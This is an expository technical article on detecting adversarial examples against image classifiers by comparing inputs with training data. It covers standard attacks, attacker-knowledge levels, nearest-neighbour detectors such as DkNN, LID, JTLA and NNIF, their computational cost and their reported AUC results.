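# Detecting adversarial examples by comparison with training data, without exhaustive nearest-neighbour search

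## Adversarial examples, representations and the cost of comparing with all training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research on these examples concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs by amounts that a person can hardly see, and the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

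One response to adversarial examples is to build models that are harder to fool. Another is to add a detector, a separate test that accepts or flags an input before anyone uses the model's output. The detector only has to decide whether to trust the model's answer, not find the right class. Some detectors do this by comparing the input with training data. They flag a new image if the model processes it in a way that resembles none of the examples it learned from, or that resembles examples of a class other than the one it predicts. An exact comparison uses every stored training example, often many times over, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation.

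### The definition and the standard attacks

Write $x$ for a clean image, as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $f(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, state the attacker's goal as finding an input $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

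The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The definition only makes sense if the model classified $x$ correctly to begin with.

The bars around $x' - x$ stand for a measure of size, and three are in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line length. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. An $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 therefore lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, with no limit on how many values change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use all three measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but caution that none is a perfect measure of what people see as similar.

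*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Networks rely heavily on weighted sums of their inputs. If an attacker moves each of $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so changing each by one brightness step (1/255 of the range) shifts the sum by about a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So a detector cannot simply measure how noisy an image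 is.

The six attacks that recur in published results all use gradients, which give the direction in pixel space that changes the model's error or a class score fastest.

- L-BFGS, the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, takes its name from the optimisation routine inside it and looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that makes the model output a chosen wrong class.
- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the model's error on the correct class.
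- The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, repeats FGSM in small steps and after each one clips the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, works like BIM but begins at a random point inside the allowed region, often with many restarts.
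- DeepFool, from *DeepFool* (2015) by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, treats the classifier as locally linear, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, which stops falling once the chosen wrong class outscores every other class by a set margin.

FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the error as far as they can within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, while L-BFGS, DeepFool and CW try to keep the change small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes to handwritten digits were on average about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed on the same network. Smaller changes are presumably harder to detect, so detection results reported for FGSM alone deserve some suspicion.

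Kurakin and colleagues point out that these attacks are not guaranteed to make a classifier give the wrong label, so a careful test of a detector excludes the images on which they fail. In *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues kept only the 91 to 94% of FGSM images that had changed the classifier's answer.

FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool are old attacks, but detectors are still commonly tested against them. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses all four on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. It adds a newer attack, Diff-PGD, for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

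### Representations and distances

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced, transforms it, and passes on a new list:

$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x))).$$

An input's representation at layer $l$ is the list that layer $l$ outputs for it. Early layers of an image network detect shapes and colours, later ones combine these into something closer to objects, and the last produces one score per class. After training, an engineer can run every training image through the network once and save its representation at each layer along with its correct label. This collection is the reference set. At each layer it forms a cloud of labelled points, and a new image adds one more point.

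Comparing points requires a distance. Euclidean distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ of length $d$ is

$$\lVert a - b \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2},$$

and cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two can disagree about which point is nearest. Take $a = (3,4)$. Its Euclidean distance to $(4,3)$ is 1.4 and to $(6,8)$ it is 5, so $(4,3)$ is the neighbour. By cosine similarity $(6,8)$ wins with exactly 1, against 0.96, because cosine ignores length. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the disagreement, since then $\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$ and both measures rank the neighbours in the same order.

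Either measure would also work on raw pixels, without a network. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) argues that neighbours in pixel space change under even minor noise, so it measures distances between representations instead.

Suppose an attack has altered a picture of a panda so that the network outputs "school bus". The picture still looks like a panda, but its representation at the final layer is close to those of school buses. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reason that at least one layer in between must have moved the representation from one class towards the other. A detector that looks up the nearest training examples at every layer should therefore find pandas at some layers and buses at others, whereas the neighbours of an ordinary bus photograph would more consistently be buses. The altered picture's representation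 may also be far from all the training examples. A detector can use the neighbours' labels, their distance, or both.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a working detector. The representation may cross from one class to another without Euclidean distance or cosine similarity showing it. Early layers do not sort images neatly by class, so even an unaltered image of a bus may have pandas among its neighbours there. The same crossing must also happen when a network misclassifies an unaltered image. Goodfellow and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. Computer-vision researchers often use the distance between a network's representations to measure how different two images look, yet an adversarial example looks the same as the original image and is classified differently. A detector of this kind therefore depends on some layers still holding evidence of what the image shows, and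 only experiments can establish whether they do.

An input can also be far from the training data without being adversarial. For example, a photograph of an animal that is not among the classes is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the training data, even if nobody has tampered with it. A detector that flags inputs far from the training data will flag this photograph too, which many operators would welcome, but the flag is not evidence of an attack.

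Papernot and McDaniel check every layer, while *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* uses only the penultimate one, because the other hidden layers produce very long vectors, may not capture meaning well, and can mix the classes together. Those are good reasons for finding similar images, but relying on the penultimate layer looks riskier against an attacker, because it feeds directly into the output that the attack has changed.

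### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, whereas in a black-box attack the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection because adversarial examples can transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the images that fooled one network also fooled others with different settings or training data.

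Knowledge of the detector is a separate matter, and detection results mean little without it. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but is unaware that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and which representations it examines, but has neither its internal details nor its training data.
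- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier and the detector completely, and can search for an image that fools both together.

If an attacker has limited knowledge of a detector that compares inputs with training data, the main thing they lack is the reference set, which may not stay secret for long. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which studies attacks on classifiers without a separate detector, notes that an attacker with limited knowledge can gather substitute data, for instance by recording network traffic or collecting emails from another source. The same method would give an attacker a rough copy of the reference set.

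An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector to defeat it. Most headline figures in this field come from the zero-knowledge setting, which Carrara and colleagues themselves describe as usually over-optimistic, though it is the basic benchmark for any new detector. A detector that fails in this setting is not worth testing further. Success shows that ordinary attacks leave traces, but not whether the detector would catch attackers who try to remove them.

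### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector usually gives each input a score, such as its distance to the nearest training examples, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

Suppose four adversarial images score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four clean ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, the detector catches three of the four adversarial images and wrongly flags one clean one:

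| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 9, 8 | none | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 9, 8, 6 | 7 | 75% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 9, 8, 6, 3 | 7, 4 | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 13 of the 16 such pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

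The AUC covers every threshold, including many that no operator would accept. If a service can tolerate at most one false alarm per hundred clean images, only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates up to 1% matters, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly there. The AUC also varies with the attack. The best detector of Carrara and colleagues reached 0.997 on PGD images and 0.854 on L-BFGS images, so an average over attacks depends partly on which ones the testers chose.

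### What the full comparison costs

Finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of an input, the $k$ members of the reference set closest to it, is simple in principle. The detector computes the distance from the input to every member and keeps the $k$ smallest. This is exhaustive search. One distance between vectors of length $d$ takes about $d$ small arithmetic steps, so with $N$ training examples and $L$ layers the work for each new input is proportional to

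$$N \times d \times L,$$

or, when the layers differ in length, to $N \times (d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_L)$. Memory follows the same formula, since the detector has to keep every one of those numbers.

With 50,000 training images and 10 layers, each represented by a vector of 1,000 numbers, for example, each new image requires 500 million steps, and the reference set takes up 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. With a million training images, this rises to 10 billion steps and 40 gigabytes. Real vectors can be much longer. The first layers of the fairly small networks that Papernot and McDaniel tested produce tens of thousands of activations each. Designers can shorten the vectors by averaging each feature over all positions in the image, but this discards information about where something occurred.

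A network takes the same time to classify an image whether it was trained on ten thousand examples or ten million, because training condenses the data into a fixed number of weights. Exhaustive search compares the image with all $N$ training examples, so its running time grows with $N$, and the detector can easily need more computation than the model it protects.

There are four main ways to cut the bill:

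- Search faster. An index steers the detector towards a promising part of the reference set, so that it finds most of the true neighbours without examining everything. The score stays nearly the same, but the detector usually still has to store all the vectors.
- Measure distances to a few fixed points, for example one typical representation per class, and use those in place of distances to neighbours.
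- Train the fixed points, or the space in which the detector measures distance, so that clean and altered inputs separate more clearly.
- Summarise the training data statistically, for instance by the mean of each class and the way its members spread around that mean, and ask how unusual the new input is under that summary.

In the illustration above, using one fixed point for each of 10 classes would reduce the work from 500 million steps to 100,000, and the memory from 2 gigabytes to 400 kilobytes, because the method would no longer look for neighbours among the training examples. But a class of images may form several separate clusters at a given layer, and a single point in the middle of them can lie far from every real example.

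## Building an exact nearest-neighbour detector

An exact detector compares each new input with the whole reference set. Researchers published the main versions between 2017 and 2021, and these differ mostly in what they compute from the neighbours once they have found them. The procedure around that computation is much the same each time. Before the detector goes into service, an engineer

- chooses one or more layers of the trained network,
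- builds the reference set for those layers, and
- sets a threshold using images that played no part in training.

For each new input, the detector then

- records the class that the network predicts and the input's representation at the chosen layers,
- finds the $k$ nearest neighbours at each layer by exhaustive search, and
- turns the labels of those neighbours, their distances or both into a score, and compares the score with the threshold.

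### Counting votes for the predicted class

The simplest score is the share of neighbours whose label matches the network's prediction. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, proposed it as a measure of how far to trust the prediction. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$, whose neighbours have labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the score is

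$$s(x,c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,[c_i = c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the $i$-th neighbour has label $c$ and 0 if it does not. Setting every weight $w_i$ to 1 gives a plain count. The alternatives $1/i$ and $1/d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the neighbour's distance, make close neighbours count for more.

Suppose the network labels an image "school bus", and the image's four nearest neighbours are a panda at distance 1, a school bus at distance 2 and two more pandas at distance 4. The score for "school bus" is 0.25 by plain count, 0.24 with rank weights and 0.18 with distance weights. A detector that flags scores below 0.5 would flag this image in all three cases.

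Carrara and colleagues tested the score on OverFeat, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used one layer, pool5, which outputs 1,024 feature maps of 6 by 6 positions, and averaged each map to a single number. They set $k$ to 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class. The test set had one correctly classified photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, plus one FGSM and one L-BFGS version of each photograph, with a wrong class picked at random as the target.

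Accuracy here is measured at the threshold where the share of clean images wrongly flagged equals the share of adversarial images missed, so guessing would give 50%. With distance weights and unprocessed representations, accuracy was 70.4%. Rescaling every vector to length 1 raised it to 79.1%. The best result, 85.0%, came from principal component analysis with whitening, which finds the directions in which the stored vectors vary most, keeps the top 256, and rescales them so that all vary equally. Without the rescaling, a few features with large values can dominate the distance.

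An accuracy of 85% at this threshold means flagging 15% of clean images, which few services could tolerate. With the threshold lowered to about 0.002, the detector kept more than 98% of the clean images and still caught over half of the L-BFGS images and over 40% of the FGSM ones. If all neighbours' votes counted equally, this threshold would correspond to 2 votes out of 1,000, so the detector flags only predictions with almost no support among the neighbours. Many correct predictions have only modest support, and the score would make a poor classifier.

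The adversarial images that scored highest, and so escaped detection, were mostly those whose true and wrong classes look alike, such as a basenji dog that the network labelled an Arctic fox. Picking targets at random among 1,000 classes makes such pairs rare, so the test attacks were probably easier to detect than real ones would be. The score also separated correct predictions from the network's errors on ordinary images with only 63.6% accuracy, presumably because a naturally confusing image resembles the wrong class at pool5 too.

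For training, the method needs only the network and its training set, but finding the equal-error threshold also requires adversarial examples. The paper gives no running time. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, so an exhaustive search over vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about 1.3 billion steps per input. Cutting the vectors to 256 numbers reduces this to about 330 million steps, and here it also made detection more accurate.

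### Counting disagreements at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel introduced Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) in March 2018. It extends the vote to every layer and adds a principled way to decide how much disagreement is too much. Let $\Omega_\lambda$ be the list of labels of the $k$ nearest training examples at layer $\lambda$. The nonconformity of input $x$ with a candidate class $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

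$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \bigl|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\bigr|.$$

Whether a given count is high depends on the network and the data, so DkNN compares it with a calibration set, a few hundred labelled clean images held back from training. The engineer computes the nonconformity of each calibration image with its correct label and stores the results as a list $A$. For a new input, each candidate class then gets an empirical p-value, the share of calibration images that fit their own class no better than $x$ fits class $j$:

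$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN predicts the class with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility of the prediction. It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose DkNN uses three layers and $k = 4$, and the network labels an image "bus". The image's neighbours are three pandas and a bus at the first layer, two of each at the second, and four buses at the third. The nonconformity is $3+2+0 = 5$ for "bus", $1+2+4 = 7$ for "panda" and 12 for any other class. If ten calibration images scored 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8, two of them are at 5 or above, so the p-value of "bus" is 0.2. Only one is at 7 or above, so the p-value of "panda" is 0.1. DkNN therefore predicts "bus" with a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9. An ordinary bus photograph with one neighbour from another class would have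 a nonconformity of 1 and a credibility of 0.7. Confidence is high for the suspicious image because no other class fits well either, so credibility is more useful for detection.

The calibration step ties the threshold to a false-alarm rate. If clean inputs resemble the calibration images, the p-value of the correct class falls below 0.05 for at most about 5% of them. Credibility is never lower than that p-value, so flagging every input with credibility below 0.05 should produce false alarms on at most about 5% of clean inputs. Calibration does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of attacks.

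Papernot and McDaniel used $k = 75$ and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. They tested three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). On clean images DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone. On adversarial images it recovered the correct class more often, by margins that depended heavily on the attack. The first figure in each cell is the network's accuracy and the second is DkNN's:

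| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1%, 54.9% | 0.7%, 16.8% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3%, 28.6% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 4.7%, 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3%, 22.3% | 6.5%, 13.6% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

Detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. On GTSRB, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the network often gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. This is encouraging, but it does not establish how well DkNN detects attacks, because a threshold of 0.5 could flag up to half of all clean images. The evidence is clearer for out-of-distribution inputs. Average credibility was 6% when the digit classifier was given pictures of letters and 15% when the house-number classifier was given CIFAR-10 pictures, while the networks' probabilities averaged 33% and 52%.

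Credibility can also be high on an adversarial image if DkNN recovers the true class. This is harmless if DkNN's prediction replaces the network's. If the network's prediction is kept, the detector should also flag any input on which the two predictions differ. Otherwise, it will miss the adversarial images that DkNN classifies correctly.

DkNN needs no adversarial examples for training. Its published version finds neighbours approximately, because Papernot and McDaniel used hashing to handle the very long vectors from early layers. They compared vectors by cosine similarity.

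### Where the neighbours change class

DkNN did much better against CW than against BIM, and a later study of hidden layers suggests why. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) trained two small networks on MNIST and a deeper one on CIFAR-10, and made about 12,000 adversarial images per attack type for each network. They used four attacks that each keep a different measure of change small: one of their own for $L_0$, the elastic-net attack (EAD, a variant of CW) for $L_1$, CW for $L_2$ and PGD for $L_\infty$.

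They then grouped the adversarial images by original and new class, such as all the images of a 4 that an attack had made the network classify as a 9. At each layer they found an image's $k$ nearest neighbours among the training examples of those two classes only, and computed the share that belonged to the original class. Unlike a raw distance, this share can be compared across layers of different sizes.

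In the first layers most neighbours usually belonged to the correct class, whatever the attack. Further on, the attacks diverged:

- For CW and EAD, the correct class often still had the majority near the last hidden layer, even though the network's output was wrong.
- For the $L_0$ attack, the wrong class eventually took a slight majority.
- For PGD, the neighbours tended to flip completely. In the fully connected MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all of them came from the wrong class after several layers, while in the convolutional MNIST network the flip came only at the end.

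Some of this may reflect how much each attack changed the images. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ distance between an adversarial image and its original was 1.46 for PGD and 0.21 for CW. A second measurement, the distance from each image to the region spanned by nearby examples of each class, gave broadly similar results.

So the switch from one class to another, which Papernot and McDaniel expected between the input and the output, can happen as late as the output layer. That suits a vote-counting detector, since even the last hidden layer then contradicts the prediction. PGD is harder to detect because the late layers match the wrong prediction. The evidence against it lies in earlier layers, where a detector has to distinguish it from the ordinary mixing of classes. BIM is similar in design to PGD, which would explain DkNN's low figures for it. However, the networks in this study were small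 and the measurement included only the two classes in question, so real neighbourhoods are messier than these shares suggest.

Pócoš and colleagues also found that clean images were, on average, closer to the class the attack later produced than to the other wrong classes. An attacker who accepts any wrong label will therefore tend to get the label of a similar class, and the vote score of Carrara and colleagues failed in such cases.

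### Comparing the label counts with what is normal at each layer

DkNN adds up disagreeing neighbours across layers, giving each the same weight. But a clean image of a bus may routinely have pandas among its neighbours at an early layer, while even one panda may be unusual at a late layer. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) address this in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* with a method called JTLA ("joint statistical testing across DNN layers for anomalies").

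At each layer JTLA counts how many of the $k$ neighbours belong to each class and applies a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how surprising those counts are for a clean input with the same predicted class. The standard statistic for such a test is

$$G = 2\sum_{j} k_j \ln\frac{k_j}{k\,\pi_j},$$

where $k_j$ is the number of neighbours from class $j$ and $\pi_j$ is the share that class normally has.

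Suppose that at some layer, clean images predicted as buses have on average 80% buses, 10% pandas and 10% dogs among their neighbours. An input with 8 buses, 1 panda and 1 dog scores 0. One with 4 buses, 3 pandas and 3 dogs scores 7.6, and one with 4 buses, 5 pandas and 1 dog scores 10.5. A plain vote gives both inputs with 4 buses a score of 0.4. The test rates the one with 5 pandas as more suspicious because its non-bus neighbours are concentrated in one class, as they would be if the image were really a panda.

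JTLA repeats the comparison for every class that might be the true one, since a panda image altered to be classified as a bus should look unusual for a bus but fairly normal for a panda. It converts each result into a p-value to put all layers on the same scale, then combines the p-values into one score. It can also test layers in pairs, to catch combinations that are unusual even when each layer alone looks normal. Raghuram and colleagues make this step optional because it becomes inefficient beyond a few tens of layers, as the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten layers to 1,225 for fifty.

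The reference data are labelled clean images separate from the network's training set, and the method uses no adversarial examples for training or tuning. Raghuram and colleagues tested it on three image datasets, with three established attacks, out-of-distribution inputs and an attack they designed against neighbour-based detectors. They report that it compares well with five other detectors.

### Measuring how the neighbours are spaced

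A neighbour search also returns distances, which the label-based scores use only as weights, if at all. The obvious approach, flagging inputs whose neighbours are far away on average, can miss adversarial examples because it ignores how the neighbours are spread. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two points, one of them adversarial, that each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance but spread differently.

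Their measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), starts from geometry. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $m$. If data fill the space evenly around a point, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows the same way, so counting neighbours at increasing distances reveals $m$. Formally, if $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$, then

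$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. Given the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

For distances 1, 2 and 4, the three logarithms are $\ln(1/4) = -1.386$, $\ln(2/4) = -0.693$ and $\ln 1 = 0$. Their average is $-0.693$, so the estimate is $1/0.693$, or about 1.44. Distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged, because it depends only on the ratios between distances. A high value means that the neighbours are all at about the same distance.

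Ma and colleagues expect this pattern around adversarial examples. Real images vary in relatively few ways, so their representations lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attack, which can change every pixel independently, pushes the image slightly off that surface. Its neighbours there lie in several directions and belong to more than one class. In their illustration, the adversarial point has an estimated LID of 4.36, compared with 1.53 for the normal point.

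The detector computes one LID value per layer and passes these values to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each value and outputs a probability. The regression trains on adversarial examples, clean images, and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial change. The noisy images are included so that it does not learn to flag noise in general.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with FGSM, two forms of BIM, a version of CW, and JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, the AUC ranged from 0.824 for FGSM to 0.998 for the form of BIM that continues after the label changes. The form that stops as soon as the label changes was much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.825. A regression trained only on FGSM images reached AUCs of 0.823 to 0.933 on the other four attacks.

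LID scored high on the longer BIM attack, whereas DkNN recovered very few BIM images. An attack that drives an image deep into the wrong class gives it neighbours whose labels match the prediction, but those neighbours may be oddly spaced. Detectors that use labels probably fail on different attacks from those that use distances, though the comparison is loose because LID had trained on this attack and DkNN had not.

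Ma and colleagues write that searching the full dataset can be "prohibitively expensive", so they estimate LID from a random batch of 100 training images, with $k$ at 20 or 30. The published LID detector is therefore already a crude shortcut, since its "neighbours" make up a fifth or more of the batch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable with batches this small, but argue that the regression makes up for it. Batches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC, so searching the full dataset would presumably do better still.

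### Comparing neighbours with influential training examples

Being near an input in representation space does not prove that a training example had anything to do with the network's answer. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, measure that separately. An influence function estimates how the network's error on an input $x$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to a training example $z$:

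$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\nabla_\theta$ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the error curves as the weights change. Training examples that supported the network's prediction are called helpful, and those that worked against it are called harmful.

An image's most helpful training examples are usually among its nearest neighbours if it is clean, but tend not to be if it is adversarial. The NNIF detector finds the $M$ most helpful and $M$ most harmful examples, with $M$ between 30 and 500, and looks up each one's distance from the input and its rank in the full list of neighbours. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images then uses these distances and ranks to classify the input. The distances to the helpful examples contribute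 most to detection. On DeepFool images from CIFAR-10, they alone gave an AUC of 0.998 at the penultimate layer, the same to three decimals as all the features together.

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against the FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool, CW, PGD and EAD attacks. Its AUC was between 0.951 and 1.000 on CIFAR-10, but fell to 0.772 for DeepFool and 0.749 for EAD on CIFAR-100. NNIF beat LID in every test, and beat DkNN in every test except EAD on CIFAR-100.

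NNIF probably requires the most computation of these methods. Each new input needs an influence score for every training example, which takes far longer to compute than a distance. Training the detector takes up to 49 million such scores for the clean images alone, one for each pair of 49,000 training and 1,000 validation images. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues computed influence for only 10,000 randomly chosen training examples, and they write that practical use would require much faster computation.

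### Classifying the neighbourhood as a graph

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a second neural network to learn what matters about an input's neighbours. The reference set contains clean images and an adversarial version of each. For a new input, the method finds the five nearest members at the last hidden layer, then the five nearest to each of those. It links the input to all the neighbours it keeps, and uses a learned rule to link neighbours to each other based on the distance between them. A graph attention network, which combines information along the links, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial.

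When the detector had trained on the same attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.999 for FGSM, 0.914 for PGD, 0.897 for CW and 0.840 for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. Without adversarial images in the reference set, the AUC for PGD fell to 0.856. The links between neighbours made less difference on CIFAR-10, where the AUC for PGD was still 0.872 without them. They mattered more on ImageNet, where adding them raised the AUC for CW from 0.774 to 0.861.

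Detection took about 1.5 seconds per image. The time was nearly the same for CIFAR-10, whose reference set was built from 5,000 images, and ImageNet, whose reference set was built from 40,000. The neighbour search was therefore probably a small part of the total, so a faster index would probably save little time unless the reference set were much larger.

Abusnaina and colleagues also ran DkNN and LID, and their results on CIFAR-10 differ sharply from those of Cohen and colleagues:

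| Detector | Tested by | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Cohen and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.969 |
| DkNN | Abusnaina and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.512 | 0.615 |
| LID | Cohen and colleagues | 0.982 | 0.932 | 0.978 |
| LID | Abusnaina and colleagues | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.556 |
| NNIF | Cohen and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| Neighbourhood graph | Abusnaina and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.897 |

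DkNN detects adversarial examples well in one paper and performs close to chance in the other. The two teams attacked different networks, and Abusnaina and colleagues chose the smallest changes that still fooled the network more than half the time. They ran DkNN on outputs from every block of the network, with $k = 200$. Cohen and colleagues used only the penultimate layer, because they found that DkNN performed very poorly on all layers, and set $k$ near 4,900. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences, so the figures for NNIF and the neighbourhood graph do not show which method is better. Measuring how much accuracy a shortcut loses requires running the exact version on the same network and images.

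### Choosing the layers, k and the distance

Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, a longer follow-up to the 2017 paper, ran the vote score at twelve successive layers of InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier. They attacked it with one-step FGSM and with a 20-step version, both aimed at a random wrong class. Accuracy at the equal-error threshold, with distance weights, was as follows:

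| Layer | One-step FGSM | 20-step FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| First of the twelve | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| Eighth, the best overall | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Last of the twelve | 74.5% | 52.8% |

The first layer does badly because it does not yet separate the classes. The last layer does badly against the 20-step attack because the attack has moved the representation into the wrong class by that layer, as PGD did in the measurements of Pócoš and colleagues. Testing only with one-step FGSM would have favoured the last layer, which is nearly useless against the stronger attack.

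The best layer also depends on the score. For LID on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that CW images stood out most clearly at the last layer and hardly at all in the convolutional layers. Using every layer, weighted by a regression, can raise the AUC, but it makes the detector more dependent on the attack it trained on. With all layers, the AUC of NNIF on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.878 to 1.000. But when Cohen and colleagues trained it on FGSM and tested it on DeepFool, the AUC fell from 0.980 with the penultimate layer alone to 0.798 with all layers. The neighbourhood graph also depends on its training attack, scoring only 0.631 on PGD after training on CW. Raghuram and colleagues object to training on known attacks for this reason.

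Published values of $k$ range from 5 for the neighbourhood graph to about 4,900 for DkNN in the tests of Cohen and colleagues. LID needs a $k$ that is small relative to the sample, because it describes the immediate surroundings of a point. A vote benefits from a larger $k$, up to about the size of a class, because it averages out stray neighbours. With 5,000 images per class and $k = 10{,}000$, the right class could get at most half the votes. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 4,900 is the number of training images per class. At that size the vote compares whole classes rather than local neighbourhoods, which suggests that a few well-chosen points per class might work as well. The best $k$ also depends on the attack. For DkNN on CIFAR-100, it was 500 against PGD and 10 against EAD.

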